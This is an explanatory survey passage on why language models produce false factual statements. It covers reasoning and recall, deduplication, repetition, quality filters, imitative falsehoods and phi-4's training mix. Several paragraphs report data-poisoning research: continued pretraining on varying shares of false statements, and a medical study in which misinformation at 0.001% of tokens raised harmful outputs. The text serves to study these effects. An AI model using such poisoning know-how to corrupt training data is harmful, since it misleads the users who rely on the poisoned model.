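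In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models, which kept the stored knowledge constant. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the repeated sentence and 27.9% on average with ordinary reasoning, so the extra computation helped even when the text was meaningless.

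The content of the reasoning mattered more when the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. Models often recalled related facts that made the answer easier to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but gave the right one when it reasoned and listed the earlier kings first. When the researchers removed any statement that revealed the answer and gave the model only the remaining facts, with reasoning off, it still answered correctly. Filler text of the same length didn't help.

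The related facts a model states in its reasoning can also be false. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct in 41% of cases when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, and in 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers, which explains part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Choosing only attempts whose facts had passed a web search check would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. Reinforcement learning may also help models recall facts better, as *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found.

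### How far the Wikipedia results apply

WikiProfile measures recall of facts from Wikipedia, which is among the sources best covered in training data because developers are likely to include it and many other sites copy or paraphrase it. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the tested facts from the least popular fifth of Wikipedia pages, but even those pages may be far better covered than a local newspaper or a parish register. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other sources.

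Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested more obscure facts. The questions fall into seven levels of difficulty, and some are about the founding years of little-known institutions or the work of computer scientists with few citations. GPT-5, which had encoded nearly all of the WikiProfile facts, correctly answered about 44% of the questions on the second-hardest level. On the hardest level, the best models correctly answered about 22–28%, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

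Li's test can't show how common such gaps are. It assigned questions to levels by which of six reference models could answer them, and the hardest level contains only questions that even the strongest of these could not answer, so low scores there are partly a result of that selection. The test also measures only whether a model answers correctly, so a model may fail a question even though it has stored the fact.

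Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without it. The benefit was greatest on moderately difficult questions and disappeared on the hardest ones. Reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has encoded, so the lack of benefit on the hardest questions suggests that most of the facts they required were missing from the models.

More text may not have taught models many of the less obscure facts either. Among open models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li found no clear improvement with release date among 100 models of known size released from September 2023 to June 2026. Newer models have generally trained on more text, so this is evidence against the optimistic view. But models that abstain more often score lower on Li's test, which could hide some improvement, and the margin of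 error allows for a gain of up to about 4 points a year. The steady gains Wu and colleagues found came from much shorter training runs of up to 500 billion tokens, so extra text may help less once a model has trained on trillions.

### Which facts lack data, capacity or access

When the largest models get facts covered by Wikipedia wrong, it is mainly because they fail to recall facts they have encoded. The best models in Calderon and colleagues' study had failed to encode only 2–5% of the facts, so adding text that supplied the missing facts could have corrected few of their errors. New wordings of facts, better post-training and reasoning could correct more.

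Small models are more often limited by capacity. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had not encoded most of the same facts, although the larger models had learned them from available text. Adding more facts to a small model's training data could make the problem worse. A developer would do better to use a larger model, or to choose which facts the small one should learn.

Missing data is the most likely problem for obscure facts that even the largest models can't produce with reasoning. Adding a specialised archive to the training data could supply some of these facts, if the training text repeats each one often enough for the model to retain it. For facts that nobody has published, such as the birthdays of most private individuals, a model can avoid a false answer only by abstaining.

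## How repetition and deduplication affect false statements

A fact usually has to appear several times in the training data before a model can recall it. Deduplication, the routine deletion of repeated text before pretraining, removes some of this repetition but not all, because it deletes copies of a text and a fact can also recur in different words. If fifty websites carry the same obituary, most deduplication methods keep one copy. But if two journalists write separate obituaries of the same person, both stay in the data, so the date of birth still appears twice.

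### How developers find copies

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) described two deduplication methods that developers still use. The first finds exact copies of passages. Software joins all the training documents into one long string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. Copies of a passage end up next to each other in the sorted list, so a single pass finds them all. The researchers deleted repeated passages of 50 tokens or more.

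The second method finds nearly identical documents. Software breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words, then divides the number of sequences two documents share by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair would take too long, so a technique called MinHash reduces each document to a numerical signature, and the software compares only documents whose signatures partly match. This catches, for example, two flight adverts that differ only in their destinations and months. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that this step cut a collection of 12.7 billion web documents to 9.8 billion.

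Deleting near-copies can also delete facts. Many of the near-copies that Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found were computer-generated pages, identical except for names, places or dates. If a website has a page for each footballer, and the pages differ only in the name and birthday, deleting near-copies may remove most of the birthdays. The researchers did not study how often facts are lost this way.

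### What deduplication improves

One benefit of deduplication is that models copy less of their training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the web collection C4 and let them write without a prompt. After one pass through the original text, 1.9% of the tokens in the model's output belonged to long passages copied word for word from the training data. For models trained on deduplicated text, the figure was below 0.2%. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that these models memorised less, but noted that no practical method finds every copy.

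Deduplication also makes tests more reliable. In C4, 4.6% of the test documents had a near-copy in the training text, and in a news collection 14.4% did. A model can do well on these documents from memory, which inflates its test score.

The third benefit is less wasted computation. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them unique and 10% from a small set of repeated text. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model predict new text only about as well as a model half its size. Repeating a larger set a few times did less harm, and so did repeating a tiny set many thousands of times. The researchers suspect that the damage peaks when a model can memorise the repeated text but needs much of its capacity to do so.

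Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths matched to model size, again making 10% of the tokens repeats. In the worst case, their largest model, with 344 million parameters, predicted only as well as a model trained without repetition using about two thirds of the computation. That estimate depends on a curve fitted to only six models. The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to about 155 at 344 million. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) similarly found that the harm from reusing data grows faster than the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models.

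None of these studies measured factual accuracy. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues measured copying and how well models predicted text, and acknowledged that deduplication might make models worse at answering questions from memory. The later studies also mainly measured prediction. A model could predict new text slightly worse and still recall the repeated facts better, so these results show that repetition can make prediction worse, but not that it causes falsehoods.

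### When removing more copies stops helping

FineWeb is a public training collection built from 96 snapshots of the web. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, first removed near-copies across all the snapshots, which cut about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. A model trained on a sample of the remaining text did little better than one trained on text with the near-copies left in. Removing near-copies only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results.

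To find out why, the researchers took a snapshot from 2013 that had lost about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the surviving tenth and another on the removed text, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text contained more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. Useful pages presumably tend to stay online or get copied, so they appear in many snapshots. Deleting the repeats therefore leaves a larger share of junk.

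*FineWeb2* (2025) used this to choose which documents to repeat. It removed near-copies across all snapshots but recorded how many copies each document had. It found that documents with no copies and documents with very many were both of below-average quality, so it repeated documents from the best groups in between, up to ten times. This generally improved results. Both FineWeb projects used general benchmarks, which mix some knowledge questions with tests of common sense and reading.

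Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent did test factual recall, in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 30 billion parameters on differently deduplicated versions of a collection of educational web pages. Each model trained on the same number of tokens, 295 billion. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly on two factual tests.

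| Treatment of the text | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 25.9% | 78.8% |
| Near-copies of whole documents removed | 27.7% | 77.9% |
| The same, then one copy kept of each repeated line or sentence | 24.3% | 77.4% |
| The same, then a variable number of copies kept | 28.1% | 78.9% |

The variable rule keeps more copies of short passages that recur a few times, and fewer of long or very common ones. By its formula, it keeps all 4 copies of a 100-character sentence that appears 4 times, 11 copies of one that appears 33 times, and 1 copy of one that appears 200 times. The most repeated passages were mainly menus, copyright notices and adverts, while those with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

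Keeping a single copy gave the lowest score on both tests. The software ignored differences in numbers when it matched ordinary sentences, so it may have treated two sentences with different dates as copies and deleted one of the facts. The score differences are small, though, and each result apparently comes from one training run. The scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

### Controlling how often facts appear

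In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026), Miao and Kearns directly tested how repetition affects false statements. They drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, so a few facts had many copies and most had few, then sampled training examples at random from the resulting pool. By changing the shape of the distribution, they changed the singleton rate while keeping the number of examples the same.

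The simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each training example was an entry from a film database, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. A bigram model can name an actor and a real co-star, then continue with a film that the co-star made with someone else.

Miao and Kearns defined the hallucination rate as the share of freely generated statements that were false. This rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. Kalai and Vempala's bound allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate if a model is miscalibrated, and Miao and Kearns's models became less well calibrated as singletons became more common.

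The researchers then made the bigram models count some examples twice. In some cases, doing this for 312 of 5,000 examples (about 6%) halved the hallucination rate. Counting every example twice had no effect because it left the examples' relative frequencies unchanged.

They also fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies. For T5-Small, the data had a singleton rate of 28%. They trained the model normally for the first two thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the final stage. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

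The best time to repeat examples depended on the type of model. In the two T5 models, late repetition reduced hallucinations and early repetition made little difference. In the two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucinations by 8–10%, but late repetition increased them. Repeating examples at both stages helped neither type. Today's chatbots mostly share GPT-2's basic design, so GPT-2's smaller reduction is more relevant to them.

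Miao and Kearns write that repetition significantly reduced hallucinations in six of eight fine-tuning settings. But the significance test they describe compares the models' calibration before and after repetition. It shows that repetition changed how the models distributed their confidence, which is weaker evidence for their claim than a test on the hallucination rates would be.

### Why worse calibration can mean fewer false statements

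Suppose a calibrated model writes 100 biographies. The 60 about people its training data covers well are correct, and the 40 about people the data barely covers are wrong. If repetition doubles the probability of the first group relative to the second, the first group makes up 120 of every 160 biographies. The hallucination rate falls from 40% to 25%, although the model has learned nothing new about anyone in the second group.

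The model is now miscalibrated because it writes about some people more often than real text does. Miao and Kearns similarly explain their results by arguing that repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so the model less often generates statements from the uncertain region where rare facts and plausible falsehoods are hard to tell apart.

This helps when the model chooses what to write about, but a user who asks for a particular person's birthday has already chosen the subject. Miao and Kearns tested this case separately by giving the model a name and asking it to complete a detail. After the late repetition, T5-Small's error rate on these prompts stayed roughly the same, while the error rate of the model without extra repetition kept falling. The model with extra repetition therefore produced fewer falsehoods in free writing than the other model but was worse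 at answering questions.

The researchers describe the singleton rate as fixed during these interventions, which is true of the original sample. But if the repeats count as mentions, repeating 5% of 10,000 examples ten times lowers the singleton rate from about 28% to about 18%. The result could therefore also be an effect of giving the model text with a lower singleton rate.

### Whether developers should stop deduplicating

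Miao and Kearns argue that their findings challenge the assumption that deduplication is always beneficial. The findings do challenge a rule of keeping exactly one copy of everything, and the Tencent results support that conclusion. But the findings don't show that developers should leave web text as it is, because the experiments never compared deduplicated web text with the original. The experiments also used bigram models and fine-tuning on tidy lists of facts, which are very different from large-scale pretraining.

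The two kinds of repetition also differ in content. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations that appeared 61,036 times in C4. Deleting almost all of those copies frees training time for other text without reducing how often facts such as birthdays or court rulings appear. Miao and Kearns instead repeated short statements of fact, at most ten times. A developer can follow both findings by cutting boilerplate heavily while keeping more than one copy of useful facts.

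Choosing which facts to repeat is harder. Miao and Kearns selected examples at random and suggest that repeating facts that appear only once in the training data would work better, but they didn't test this. They also warn that a model may start to output the repeated facts where they don't belong.

### Rewording facts instead of repeating them

Developers can also add support for a rare fact by paraphrasing it. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether this helps. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, adding paraphrases raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. Chang and colleagues found that models learned less from paraphrases than from exact copies, although they forgot the copies faster.

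In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest that Allen-Zhu and Li's results may differ from those of Chang and colleagues because of the number of text sequences processed per training step. They continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 models on 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too new to be in the original training data. With 64 sequences per step, exact repetition stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then made results worse, while paraphrases kept helping until about 40. With 256 sequences per step, most of the advantage of paraphrases disappeared, probably because the other text in each step already prevented overfitting. Allen-Zhu and Li had used 96 sequences per step, and Chang and colleagues 2,048.

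Explaining the material in a new form worked better than paraphrasing it. The researchers had a language model turn each document into a textbook chapter, a blog post, and questions and answers. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model under conditions close to its original pretraining, with 1,024 sequences per step. All the trained versions received the same number of tokens about the documents.

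| Added text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and new explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The figures are accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also had the model complete sentences with an exact phrase. For conclusions, new explanations alone again did best. For facts stated in the document, they did worse than repeating the original, and the mixture did best. So for stated facts, the explanations helped the model recognise a right answer more than produce one, unless it also trained on the original. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) gained little from the explanations.

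This approach could suit rare facts because the rewriting model doesn't need prior knowledge of the subject. Among the eleven model configurations compared, the one with the least knowledge of the subjects produced the most effective explanations. But the gains were modest, the experiment lasted only 100 training steps, and Lee, Huang and colleagues didn't measure abstention.

In a small fine-tuning experiment, varied examples had a larger benefit for retention. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, a model learned 20 invented facts one after another. At the end, it correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first 19 when trained on varied examples and 2.9% when trained on repeated statements. Developers already reword web text on a large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a collection of 486 billion reworded tokens,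 though it is meant to improve general performance rather than to support rare facts in particular.

### Correcting the pull of common answers

Frequent facts can also interfere with rare ones. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions brand A's red shoes 1,000 times as often as brand B's blue ones. A model trained on it may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. This resembles the early phase that Zucchet and colleagues observed, in which models learned which answers were common before connecting them with particular people.

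PretrainRL is designed to make the common wrong answer less probable while teaching the right one. It first samples many answers to factual questions from the model and collects the ones the model favours for each type of question. It then pairs each correct answer with five wrong ones from this collection and applies direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. At the same time, it continues ordinary next-token training on the correct answers.

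The table shows accuracy on PopQA's mostly rare facts. Ordinary training used the same questions and correct answers without the wrong ones.

| Model | Before | Ordinary training | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Ordinary training on the facts produced more than two thirds of the improvement in both Qwen models, so extra exposure mattered more than suppressing wrong answers. Suppression alone lowered their accuracy, to 9.7% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger. In the Llama model, ordinary training lowered accuracy, and only combining it with suppression helped.

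These gains are weak evidence of improvement on facts that a developer hasn't identified in advance, because the researchers trained the models on PopQA's own facts, going through them three times, and then tested them on PopQA. Even so, the best model they tested, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, answered only 63% of the questions correctly. The method also lowered the smallest model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 71.8% to 66.1%.

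## How the quality of sources affects false statements

A model recalls a statement more easily when its training text repeats it, whether or not the statement is true. If most pages that mention an event give the wrong year, training on more copies of those pages teaches the model the wrong year. Developers therefore try to improve the quality of their training text as well as increase the amount, but "quality" has several meanings.

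A text can be good because its claims are true, because it packs many facts into few words, or because it is clear and educational. A parish register is mostly true and very dense, but few people would call it educational. A well-written page about nightmares may explain one idea clearly while stating hardly any facts. Most quality filters select mainly for style, so they can keep a clear, educational-sounding article that falsely claims cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis.

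### How a quality filter works

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it with simple rules. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several common filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens and recorded how much text each one kept.

| Filter | Text kept |
|---|---|
| At least two uses of common English words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
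| Little repetition within the page | 45.3% |
| Page classified as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb recipe: these three and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline recipe: the same, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft built quality classifiers, small programs that score web pages, for its phi-4 model. The developers trained the classifiers to imitate about a million quality ratings produced by a large language model. They then used the classifiers to score pages from bulk web archives and kept the small fraction with the highest scores.

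None of these steps checks a page's claims against a reliable source. The large model may give a page a lower rating for an obvious error, but a small classifier that imitates its ratings can use little besides vocabulary and phrasing. A biography with the wrong year of birth will probably get the same score as one with the right year.

Filters can also discard useful facts. Abdin and colleagues found that their classifiers favoured pages with scientific and technical keywords, so they built a separate process to recover good pages on subjects such as history, travel and entertainment. A rule against repetition might remove a table of football results.

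*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of the Ling 2.0 models rated text separately for educational level and density of knowledge. The English web text they selected was five times larger than FineWeb-Edu, a well-known collection of educational pages, and produced better results on knowledge tests. This suggests that a strict educational filter discards useful factual text, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

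Filtering improves scores on common tests. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did better on eight tests than models trained on a random selection. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved more from extra pretraining on educational Romanian pages than on unfiltered ones. The Romanian tests included translations of MMLU and ARC, whose multiple-choice exam questions resemble the text that educational filters select, so the gains may not extend to obscure facts. Multiple-choice scores also don't show whether a model would abstain if it could.

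*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that a filter may help more by removing bad pages than by finding excellent ones. It adds that small, high-quality collections are too uniform to serve as pretraining data on their own.

Mohri and colleagues go further and argue that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. They trained models repeatedly on the 670-million-token sample and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the full sample eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions. Even adding pages whose words were in random order eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model, unless those pages outnumbered the real ones by eight to one. The researchers suggest that a model can still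 learn from a scrambled page that "France" and "Paris" belong together.

This result supports collecting more text, but it doesn't mean that developers should drop their filters now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole collection, 240 trillion tokens, might overtake its RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ computing operations. That is roughly 26,000 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1, which was about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual approximation (6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens). The researchers also judged the models mainly by how well they predicted text, not by whether their answers were true.

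### Learning common misconceptions

A model can learn falsehoods by predicting human writing well. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a myth or misunderstanding. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The answer from the smallest version of GPT-3 was only that you smash a mirror, while the answer from the largest was that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans call false answers like the second "imitative falsehoods", meaning that they are probable given the training text.

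The best model in the study, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, for example, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

The researchers then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so the wording of the original questions was probably not the main problem. The larger models had apparently learned more facts and more myths.

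Some features of the test make small models look better than they are. The test counts an abstention, or a true but irrelevant reply, as truthful. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, so nearly two thirds of its truthful answers were uninformative. Lin and colleagues also dropped draft questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage against its smaller versions. However, they did not filter questions this way for GPT-Neo/J, which showed the same trend.

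All sizes of GPT-3 trained on the same number of tokens, so the trend doesn't show that adding text makes a model repeat more myths.

Lin and colleagues later added results for four newer systems, including WebGPT, which could search the web, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. The new methods raised scores, but they remained far below the human result. This fits their expectation that size alone would help little and that fine-tuning would help more. The decline with size was found in older models trained mainly to imitate text, so it doesn't show that today's larger assistants repeat more myths.

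A high score on TruthfulQA is also now hard to interpret. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them or on discussions of them. The test covers short, general questions, and Lin and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't establish truthfulness in specialised fields or long replies. When two outside researchers checked samples of the questions, about 6–7% of their judgements or answers disagreed with the answer key, although some of these disagreements were probably due to the researchers' own mistakes.

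### When true and false statements compete

Training text often contains both the right answer to a question and several wrong ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines which answers a model comes to prefer by training models from scratch on math problems that appear with both correct and incorrect solutions. The experiments vary the kind of error while keeping the frequency of errors the same.

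Earlier studies compared the probability of the right answer with that of a single wrong one, which can be misleading. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are divided equally among five wrong answers. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%. The right answer wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for truth. The researchers therefore used

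share = P(right) ÷ [P(right) + total P(wrong)]

For the copying model, this share is 50%, so anything higher indicates a preference for the right answer.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters reached a share of 59%. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than copying. A likely explanation is that a sufficiently large model can predict correct solutions more easily because they follow common rules, while it has to learn random errors one by one.

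When the errors followed a pattern that a model could learn, the preference reversed. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share fell from about 5 points above the copying level to about 7 points below it. The right answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer that the pattern selected, but the combined probability of all the wrong answers had risen.

Scattered mistakes in the training data may harm a model's accuracy less than a consistent misconception. Consistency doesn't help a model identify a correct birthday, though, because a true date follows no more of a rule than a false one. For such facts, the model's answer depends mainly on how many sources agree.

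### How much false text changes a model's answers

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured how different amounts of false text affect facts that models have already learned. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about well-established facts, such as the capital of France or the year the First World War ended. The statements covered 52 subjects, and the researchers varied the share that were false.

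| False share of the added statements | Answers matching the false claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of ambiguous answers, which matched neither the true nor the false claim or expressed no clear preference, mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. So as the false statements became more common, false answers replaced true ones without a rise in visible doubt. The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for all doses from 50% to 100%, but its detailed results show about 30% at a dose of 50%.

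Models' answers about well-known, concrete facts changed more than their answers about specialised ones, so thorough coverage in earlier training didn't fully protect the well-known facts. Often a model kept giving the correct answer for a long time, then switched abruptly.

These results suggest that removing false statements about a fact would reduce false answers about it. They don't show how well a general web filter would work, because a filter can remove only the false statements it can detect. The added text contained only statements about the chosen subjects, so the 10% dose is a share of the training text about those facts, not of all the training text.

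A medical study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025) used far less misinformation as a share of the whole training text. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make a model more likely to produce medically harmful text.

This is one token in 100,000, but it could be a large share of the text on a narrow subject. If a subject accounts for 0.002% of the training text, and false material about it accounts for 0.001%, half of the text on that subject is false. The finding therefore doesn't conflict with the much larger percentages in Churina and colleagues' study. A low rate of falsehood across the whole training text also doesn't guarantee reliable answers on every subject.

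Standard tests may not detect the damage done by false training data. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that models fine-tuned on false medical examples scored close to models fine-tuned on clean ones on common medical tests. The experiment only covered fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how often the same would happen after pretraining.

### How much of the web is false

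*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* says that 2–3% of factual claims in common web collections are demonstrably false. It cites a 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues for the figure, but doesn't say which pages were sampled, what counted as a claim or how claims were checked. Its overview diagram gives the same range as the error rate for noise in general, a broader category. The figure is therefore unsupported as an estimate of how much of the web is false.

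The paper also argues that the share of false training examples sets a minimum hallucination rate, even with unlimited data. Whether this is true depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 3% of all statements about birthdays are wrong. If every person has 97 correct mentions and 3 wrong ones, a model that has learned these frequencies and always gives the most probable date will make no errors. If it picks dates in proportion to their frequency, it will be wrong 3% of the time. If the errors are concentrated in 3% of people, whose date is wrong in every mention, the model will be wrong about all of those people either way.

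It would be more useful to know, for each fact, whether the false version outnumbers the true one. A single percentage of false statements for the whole web can't show this. More text can correct a mistake if the new sources are independent and mostly right, but not if they copy it.

Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text that looks like good text could harm a model, but report finding no large amounts of it in Common Crawl. The improvement in prediction they measured is weak evidence for this, since a model can also get better at predicting false text.

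### What 23 versions of the web show

*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of quality methods. The researchers made 23 datasets from Common Crawl and trained more than 2,000 models on them, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. They filtered 14 of the datasets, for example to remove offensive pages, garbled text or near-copies. For the other nine, they had a language model rewrite pages as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters, and used the rewritten text alone or mixed with original pages.

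They measured only loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text. For each dataset, they fitted a formula of the form

loss ≈ A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first two terms shrink as the model and the text grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become.

Changing the data altered every part of the formula, often improving one part and worsening another. The best dataset for a small model could therefore be a poor choice for a large one. With the same computing budget, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182. Mixtures of rewritten and original text gave lower loss than either alone, although the best proportion changed with scale.

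One filter came close to selecting reputable sources by using PageRank, a score based on the links that lead to a page. Training only on high-scoring pages gave better results than training on low-scoring ones, but it did not beat the unfiltered baseline. Training on pages missing from the ranking gave much better results, possibly because those pages were newer. Popularity among other websites is only a rough sign of truth, and the experiment didn't measure factual accuracy.

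Loss is a poor measure of factual accuracy because only a few words in a biography show whether the model has learned facts about the person. A model can lower its average loss by getting better at grammar or style and still get the person's birthday wrong.

The text used to measure loss can also contain falsehoods. Suppose 30% of sentences that begin "If you smash a mirror, you will" end with seven years of bad luck. A model minimises its loss on these sentences by giving that ending a probability of 30%. Its predictions are then well calibrated to what people write, but not to what is true. A fall in loss therefore isn't enough to show whether better data has improved calibration to the truth, which is the kind that matters for confident falsehoods.

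### What phi-4 gained and lost

Phi-4 is an example of how defining data quality in terms of reasoning can affect factual recall. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic text, such as exercises and worked solutions written by language models, made up 40% of those tokens. Code made up 20%, reworded web pages 15%, filtered web pages 15%, and sources such as academic papers and books 10%.

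The table compares the finished model with its predecessor of the same size.

| Test | phi-3 | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 44.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 56.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, F-score) | 7.6 | 3.0 |

The fall on SimpleQA exaggerates any loss of knowledge. In post-training, the developers taught phi-4 to abstain when it didn't know an answer, and it attempted fewer SimpleQA questions as this training went on. Its F-score fell because the metric gives no credit for abstaining. Abdin and colleagues note that the base model scored higher than the finished one, but they consider the finished model's behaviour better. On TriviaQA, phi-4 was only 0.7 points behind phi-3 after pretraining, or 1.5 points after a further stage that prepared it for longer texts.

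Abdin and colleagues found stronger evidence of a trade-off in the experiments they used to choose their model's training text. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic text, going through each source more than 20 times. It scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3 on a programming test but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. Replacing half of the text with reworded web pages cut the TriviaQA gap to 7.7 points. They also report that models trained only on synthetic text hallucinated more, but give no rate.

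The "Phi-4 Technical Report" also describes experiments with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens, which varied the mix of sources in three quarters of the text. The table shows how many points each mixture scored above or below the one eventually chosen for phi-4.

| Main training text | TriviaQA | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −3.0 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| Synthetic and reworded web pages | −3.7 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
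| Synthetic and filtered web pages | +6.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| All three in equal parts | +3.3 | −3.3 | −5.4 |

The model that trained on filtered web pages scored more than 10 points higher on TriviaQA than the one that trained on reworded pages. A plausible reason is that the web pages covered more facts, since those prepared for phi-4 contained about 1.3 trillion distinct tokens and the reworded pages only 290 billion. Rewording can make a fact easier to learn, as Lee, Huang and colleagues found with new explanations of documents, but it can't help with facts from pages that the developer never rewords.

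Abdin and colleagues give another reason for rewording. If a fact appears only in web forums, a model may give it a low probability in a chat because the style is so different. Rewriting the fact in the style of a chatbot's reply should make it easier to recall, but the researchers found that small mistakes in the source text could severely damage the synthetic documents made from it. They also replaced unreliable answers in their question collections with the answer a model gave most often, which improves accuracy only where the model's most common answer tends to be right.

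Encyclopaedic text has the advantage of stating many facts directly. Gottesman and colleagues' Wikipedia models showed that a small, reliable source can teach common facts efficiently, but that a model still needs broader text to learn many less common ones.

These experiments give more evidence about right answers than about wrong ones, because the comparisons of phi-4's training mixtures don't report abstentions. The clearest change in how often phi-4 abstained came from post-training, after the developers had settled on the pretraining data. The finished model still sometimes invented a biography when asked about a plausible but unknown name. Its more frequent abstentions also don't establish that it was calibrated.

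## What post-training does to calibration and abstention

Post-training can change how often a model abstains, as it did with phi-4, without changing the pretraining text or parameter count. In one set of experiments, described below, the same Llama model gave wrong answers to between 21% and 75% of factual questions, depending on its post-training.

### Calibration of base models

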